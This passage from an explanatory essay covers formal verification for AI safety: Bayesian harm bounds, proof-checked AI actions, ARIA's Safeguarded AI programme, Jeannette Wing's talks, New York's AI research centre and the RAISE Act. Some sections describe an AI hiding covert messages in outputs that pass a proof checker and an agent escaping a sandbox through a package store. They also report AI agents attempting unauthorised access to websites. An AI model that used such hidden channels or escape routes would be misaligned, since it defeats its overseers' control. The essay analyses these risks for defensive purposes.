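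They start with a set of theories about the world and give each theory i a prior probability P(i). After every observation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that made it likely and lowers the others. Let i* be the true theory and δ a small number of the user's choice. The first result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(i* | data) ≥ δ × P(i*) at all times

The waste water tank shows why. Suppose theory A is true and the level rises with probability 1/3 each minute, while theory B puts that probability at 2/5. Whenever the level rises, the odds of B against A are multiplied by (2/5)/(1/3) = 1.2. Whenever it falls, they are multiplied by (3/5)/(2/3) = 0.9. Since A is true, the average factor is

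1/3 × 1.2 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 1

So the odds in favour of the wrong theory do not grow on average, and neither does 1/P(A | data), which is 1 plus those odds. A quantity that is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. A's probability falls to δ times its prior only if 1/P(A | data) grows that much, so the chance of this ever happening is at most δ. The same reasoning, in the tank's certificate, showed that the water rarely reaches the rim.

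The bound on harm follows in one step. For any action x, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | x, i*) ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | x, i)] / (δ × P(i*))

The true theory's entry on the right is its probability of harm multiplied by P(i* | data)/(δ × P(i*)). By the first result, that factor is at least 1, so the entry, and therefore the maximum, is at least as large as the real risk.

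If the true theory had a prior probability of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the user must multiply the largest product by 200. Suppose the theory with that product predicts certain disaster, but its probability has fallen to one in a million. The bound is then 1 in 5,000, which is far below the worst case of certain disaster but far above a limit of one in a million. To meet that limit, no theory's product may exceed five in a billion.

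Another result lets the user drop theories that fall below a plausibility cut-off. If the cut-off is less than δ × P(i*), which is 0.5 per cent here, the true theory will stay on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The user can then take the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory on the list.

All this requires the true theory to be on the original list. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody knows P(i*), and users must assume a minimum value for it. With 1,000 equally likely theories, P(i*) is 0.001 and the multiplier rises from 200 to 20,000. Adding theories makes the list more likely to include the true one, but it also loosens the bound, as does demanding more certainty that it holds. With a prior of 0.1, a user who wants the bound to have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing must multiply by 10 million.

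The theorem also assumes that someone can calculate the probabilities exactly. With a large set of theories, an AI system would probably have to approximate the probabilities, and the theorem does not cover errors in the approximation. It also requires "harm" to be an event with a definite probability under each theory. The result therefore helps people who disagree about how the world works, provided one of them is right and they agree on what harm is.

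### Checking the output instead of the network

Hatfield-Dodds' first argument was that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He added that proofs which treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would be irrelevant to the real model. The competition results support his point about size, since the largest network there had 138 million parameters.

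Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested a way round this. Even if nobody understands an AI system, people can require it to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends:

1. People write a specification.
2. The AI system proposes an action, a plan or a program, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. Otherwise nothing happens.

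For example, an AI system could rewrite the bank program and supply the table of five states as its proof. The network's size and how it rounded its numbers wouldn't matter, because the proof is about the program. The network could even be malicious, as long as the checker works and the specification covers what matters.

Physical systems need quick decisions, and proving that a long plan is safe may be too slow. Ammann describes a design with an unverified advanced controller and a simple backup. The safety check tests only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety a short time from now. For example, a car that travels at 20 metres per second and repeats the check every tenth of a second covers 4 metres in two intervals. If it needs 25 metres to stop and the nearest obstacle is at least 29 metres away, the advanced controller may hold its speed for two more intervals, and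 the backup will still have room to brake. If the obstacle is closer, the backup takes over at once.

This check is simple arithmetic, but it depends on the measured distance and the state of the brakes. Checking the output avoids analysing the network but still requires an accurate world model.

Ammann's essay mentions another problem, that a highly intelligent AI system could hide something dangerous in an answer that passes the check. If it plans a delivery and 1,024 routes satisfy the specification, it can send 10 bits to anyone who knows the code by choosing a particular route, and a hundred such choices could carry a message of 125 characters. It can't send a message this way when only one answer is correct, as when it sorts a list of different names. That is presumably why the commenter who asked about manipulation also asked how much of the economy's work consists of tasks where people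 can verify that an answer is correct and unique.

The method works best when the output is a mathematical object, such as a program. It works less well for an answer to a worried patient, because whether the answer does harm depends on what the patient does next.

### The cost of a proof

The last objection is that even if verified systems are possible, they may arrive too late, cost too much or do too little. The standard example of the effort involved is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann writes that verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or between one and two lines per person per working day. Meanwhile, AI systems are writing code faster and faster. Her programme thesis mentions a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists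 without human help. At seL4's rate, verifying that much code would take 46 person-years.

The effort can be worthwhile. HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, built verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

AI systems are now making proofs much easier to produce. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

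Ammann also cites results for software, from a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications. A model had to write a program and a proof from each specification alone. Ordinary commercial models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. The differences suggest that success depends heavily on the language, or on the kind of task people wrote in it.

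In 2026 the developers of Lean went further and used a general-purpose AI system to translate zlib into their language. Zlib is a compression library found in almost every computer. They also proved that, for any data x,

decompress(compress(x)) = x

This is an achievement for a widely used program, since a compression library that corrupts files is worse than none. But a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation without compressing anything. The equation also doesn't cover files that the compressor never produced, which an attacker might well give the decompressor. Engineers would have to specify separately that the program makes files smaller and how it handles such inputs.

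Cheap proofs would answer the objection about cost, but not the one about what verified software can do. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, and says people should use such software wherever it beats machine learning. He doubts that it will do so at the tasks machine learning is best at, such as recognising what is in a picture. People would keep using unverified networks for those tasks and would still have to make them safe.

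He also thinks relying on AI tools that only answer questions would be unstable, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks what a robot should do next and carries out the answer. A proof about each answer would help only if the person who wrote the program chose to keep the checker.

### ARIA's changes of plan

Safeguarded AI was meant to show that guaranteed systems could arrive in time and compete, and so persuade governments and companies to require gatekeepers for powerful AI. It began with three strands:

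| Strand | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing world models and checking proofs | 22 theory projects, and £14.2 million for software and interfaces | continuing, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop AI that could use the tools | cancelled |
| Applications | nine teams, followed by a second round for physical systems | second round cancelled, and £22 million awarded to eight cybersecurity projects |

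The machine learning strand ended in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple agreed to stop because every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought general-purpose models would soon do most of what he had planned to pay for. ARIA spent the £18 million on the tools instead.

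ARIA then cancelled the second round of the applications strand, though existing projects would run to their planned end. According to ARIA, the original plan was to show a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than an all-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that the most dangerous AI systems might not become openly available, and ARIA concluded that progress had proved this assumption wrong. In May 2026 Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

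For now this mainly means protecting software from attackers who use AI. Ammann reports that Anthropic's latest models found thousands of vulnerabilities, including one in the Linux operating system that nobody had noticed since 2003 and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults, but an attacker needs only one that they haven't repaired. A proof can exclude a whole class of faults at once.

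The new projects work in eight-week cycles, and an independent team attacks what they build in each cycle. This is a much harder test than a benchmark, because the attackers can target anything the specification has left out. Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertised the call, listed awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of builders and £2 million to £3 million for the attackers. ARIA was still inviting further proposals in the autumn of 2026 and announced the eight projects only towards the end of the year, so it is too early to judge them. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

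Critics who expected verified systems to be late have been partly right. Powerful AI spread before anyone had built a gatekeeper for it, and the programme's director no longer expects the world to agree on one in time. But advances in AI also reduced the work of producing proofs enough for ARIA to attempt projects it could not have considered in 2024. Most of these projects will use AI to verify ordinary software, which is closer to what Microsoft did with device drivers than to a guarantee for an AI system that acts freely in the world.

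### What cheaper proofs leave to people

When the machine learning strand ended, Dalrymple's favourite example of a first success was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, where many connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet. For example, an AI system could write the firewall and prove that it passes on only commands that carry a valid signature from the control room.

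Proofs that can be found quickly deal with most of the third and fourth objections. Nobody has to analyse the network that wrote the firewall, because the proof is about the firewall's code. If finding a proof takes an afternoon instead of years, the company can get a new one after each update. The proofs can also help train better provers. Dalrymple points out that an AI system can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case, and a proof checker is much harder to cheat.

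But if an engineer in the control room signs a command that cuts power to a hospital, the firewall will pass it on, as specified. A faster prover alone would not prevent this, because someone still has to decide which power cuts are unacceptable, perhaps by weighing the hospital against the risk of losing the whole grid. Someone also has to find out what the command would do, which depends on how much power people are using that evening and whether the hospital's generator works.

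A fast prover can still help people find mistakes in their specifications. An engineer can try out dozens of drafts, ask what follows from each and look for surprising results, as Wing recommended in 1990. The prover might show that a draft permits every signed command, including the one that cuts off the hospital, but the engineer has to recognise this as a mistake. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, people will most need to examine the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that reveal edge cases and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can review the work of many AI agents.

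## 2024 to 2026: Wing's lectures and the New York research centre

Wing co-wrote the ambitious 2024 proposal, but in her lectures she has kept to the scheme she published in 2021. She gave a talk called "Trustworthy AI" as an online keynote in April 2022, as a keynote in Washington in October 2024, and at a summer school in June 2025. Her slides exist for the first two. Three summer school attendees, Aws Almahasneh, Luis Garcia and Vít Jelínek, compiled notes on the third, and these notes may omit things she said.

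| | April 2022 slides | October 2024 slides | June 2025 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M ⊨ P | present | present | present |
| Properties on her list | 13 | 13 | 12 (no interpretability) |
| Guaranteed safe AI | not yet proposed | paper named on the title slide | absent |
| Facts invented by AI | absent | two examples from language models | a brief mention |
| Belmont principles of research ethics | absent | present | present |
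| Worked proof about a neural network | present | absent | absent |
| Fairness under reweighted data | present | present | absent |

Her questions about data hardly changed either. In both 2022 and 2024 she asked how to specify unseen data, which distributions a proof should cover, and what counts as a counterexample. Speakers often reuse slides, so the repetition is only weak evidence that she saw no progress.

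The worked proof that Wing showed in 2022 concerned a small network that looks at two pixels, p between 4 and 6 and q between 1 and 5, and computes a score for "apple" and a score for "orange". Interval analysis gives these bounds:

apple ≥ 2.95p − 1.75q − 0.95

orange ≤ −4.95p − 1.25q + 0.95

The first bound is never below 2.1 (at p = 4, q = 5), and the second is never above −20.1 (at p = 4, q = 1). The apple score is always higher, so the network classifies every allowed pair of pixels as "apple". By October 2024 Wing had removed this example, along with two slides on PixelDP, the method that turns a privacy guarantee into a robustness guarantee. Verifiers had improved by then, so she probably cut these slides to make room for new material rather than because the methods had failed.

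Some of the new material was about language models. She presented a library search tool that summarises papers as one of AI's benefits, and invented references as a reason to worry. The slides on verification, though, still describe classifiers. Wing wrote M there as a function

f: ℝⁿ → {c₁, …, c_k}

which takes n real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one of k labels. A classifier for road signs needs a few dozen labels. A language model that chooses among 50,000 words and parts of words can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 parts each. Each choice of the next part fits her formula, but people usually care about a property of the whole answer.

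### Ethics and policy

A US commission published the three Belmont principles in 1979 to protect people who take part in research. They are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Wing gives an example of each for AI, and some of the examples would be much easier to formalize than others.

Her example of respect for persons is that people should always know when they are talking to a chatbot. A few lines of ordinary code can display a notice at the start of every conversation, and a verifier can check that code without analysing the language model. New York already requires operators of AI companions to regularly notify users that they are interacting with a bot, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

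For beneficence, she suggests weighing risks and benefits when deciding whom a self-driving car should avoid harming. Suppose swerving has a 10 per cent risk of injuring a cyclist, and braking has a 4 per cent risk of injuring each of two passengers. Braking causes fewer injuries on average, 0.08 against 0.1. But if the car's maker counts an injury to a passenger as more than 1.25 times as bad as an injury to a cyclist, swerving is the better choice. A verifier could prove that the car follows either weighting, but someone has to choose the weights first.

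In Wing's example, justice means fair risk scores in courts and fair hiring decisions. This raises again the conflict between ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria for fairness.

Wing also warned in 2024 that unethical people would use generative AI to fabricate scientific data in ways that are hard or impossible to detect, and that the public might come to distrust science. At the very least, she said, scientists should not present AI-generated content as observations of the real world. A proof about an image generator could not enforce this rule, because it concerns what scientists claim when they publish an image.

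Wing does not treat proof as a condition for using AI. In Columbia News' *Introducing Columbia AI* (2024), she described the library search tool from her slides, a Columbia project that uses generative AI. The tool retrieves papers and explains why they are relevant to the reader's question. Nobody can yet prove that these explanations are accurate, but readers can check them against the papers.

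In the same interview she said that AI "brings new risks that demand urgent attention". In her view, technology companies concentrate on bringing AI to customers, while universities can concentrate on making it trustworthy. She said only that scholars of business, policy and law were working out what it means to regulate AI, for example to ensure safety and reduce inequities, and did not endorse any particular law. Neither the interview nor the material from her three talks covers human extinction or a pause in AI development.

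New York City also chose Wing for its AI Advisory Network, which comments on how the city carries out its October 2023 AI Action Plan, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Data Science Institute Leadership Helps NYC Advance Its AI Action Plan*.

### A research centre for New York

On 21 January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a research centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, led a group of donors who gave $30 million. SUNY added $25 million for capital spending, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026).

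Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research on 10 November. More than 80 researchers will take part from their home institutions, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026). They will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million university consortium that Secunda chairs. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that about $340 million of that is public money and $160 million is private.

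The centre's original $55 million, divided equally among 80 researchers, would be less than $700,000 each. The money should go further than that suggests, because the computers already exist. The centre is still incomplete. In January SUNY promised an immediate national search for leaders and staff, and in November the state appointed Wing and Greg Morrisett as interim directors and announced a national recruiting effort.

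Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. According to the Simons Foundation's *Greg Morrisett*, he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and studies how programming languages can make software more secure and reliable. Wing was one of his doctoral advisers, so both directors come from the part of computer science that proves properties of programs.

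The centre's programme is much broader than that. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com, lists formal verification as a research area alongside the mathematical limits of AI, hardware security, interpretability, alignment and biosecurity. The researchers will also evaluate the most advanced models and develop measurements and standards for doing so.

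A photo caption in the Columbia student newspaper's *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026) quotes Wing as wanting to ensure that AI "will do no harm". This wording almost exactly matches the question she lists under safety. The aim is reasonable for a research centre, but verifying it would require specifying which harms she means.

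### Keeping agents in a sandbox

Morrisett set out a more specific goal at the launch, asking how researchers could adapt "formal methods to prevent agents from escaping their sandboxes" (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). A sandbox is a restricted environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. AI agents that companies were testing had reached outside systems several times in 2026. In *AI Must Be Used for 'Benefit of Humanity'*, Tucker (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI's systems tried to break into government and university websites without being told to.

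Morrisett presented this as a hard problem that formal methods can't yet solve. But it suits them better than most problems in AI safety. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent contact only a file server and a store of software packages. M is the program that passes on or blocks the agent's requests, and P is the property that no request goes to any other address. A proof would cover every request the agent could make, so nobody would have to analyse the agent's neural network or guess its intentions.

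The agent might still get out. If the software store downloads packages from the internet for anyone who asks, the agent can send it a request that makes it contact an outside machine:

1. The agent sends the store a request, which the sandbox permits.
2. The store contacts the outside machine on the agent's behalf.

P holds throughout because the sandbox passed on only a permitted request. To catch this, engineers have to include the store in the model and strengthen P to require that no sequence of requests leads to a message reaching an outside machine. A model checker would then return the two steps as a counterexample, much as Wing's attack graph tool found routes through a network. It would miss another route if the model left out the fact that the file server forwards e-mail.

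A testing centre can help with proof here. Morrisett also wants to understand new classes of attacks and failures. If testers find an agent escaping in an unexpected way, engineers can add the new step to the model and check every combination of it with the steps they already knew. Wing and her colleagues wanted a library of attack descriptions for the same purpose two decades earlier. Using testing to find the steps and proof to cover their combinations is more specific than Wing's general remark that the two methods complement each other.

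### Testing without the weights

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points to a "potential hole" in the programme: the centre's researchers can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. If that is right, they cannot examine a dangerous model before its release.

This limit affects proof even more than testing. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but a neural network verifier calculates its bounds from the weights, which companies usually keep secret for their most capable models. Without the weights, the centre could not prove even a narrow property of such a network, however fast its tools became. It could analyse models whose developers publish the weights, if the models are small enough for current verifiers.

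For the others, it can offer statistics. If the researchers ask a chatbot 3,000 questions drawn at random from a collection and it never reveals private information, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that it would do so for fewer than one in 1,000 questions in that collection. The collection serves as D, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who asks questions from outside it.

A proof about a sandbox avoids much of the access problem. A company could publish the sandbox's code with a proof and keep the model secret, and the centre could check the proof independently. The centre would still need evidence that the company runs its agents in that sandbox.

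### What the RAISE Act adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models that take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years for that, and 100,000 such chips would need less than 12 days. Some duties apply only to large developers, whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out the main ones:

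| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially changed model | all frontier developers | by the time of release |
| Report critical safety incidents | all frontier developers | within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | large developers | review it at least once a year |
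| Register with the state | large developers | by 1 January 2027 |
| Submit summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | large developers | every quarter, under current guidance |

The last duty partly addresses Engadget's concern about unreleased models, since a company may use a model internally long before selling it. But reading a company's own summary is very different from being able to test the model.

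A new state office called DIGIT will implement the law, and the centre will help it review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. DIGIT got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), so it may rely heavily on the centre's expertise. In November the state's attorney general set up a unit to lead enforcement (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

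The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for the leading AI companies it is a far smaller share. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits. Hochul plans to propose further AI safety laws, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

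The RAISE Act requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, and a company can comply without proving anything about its models. But it can be penalised for failing to follow its own framework. If a framework promised that agents under test could send messages only to a listed set of machines, the company would have published a property precise enough for a verifier to check, and could face a financial penalty for breaking the promise. A promise to use "appropriate isolation" would be hard for either a verifier or a court to check. When the centre's researchers review the frameworks, they could ask companies to replace vague promises with precise ones, although the law lets companies redact parts of what they publish.
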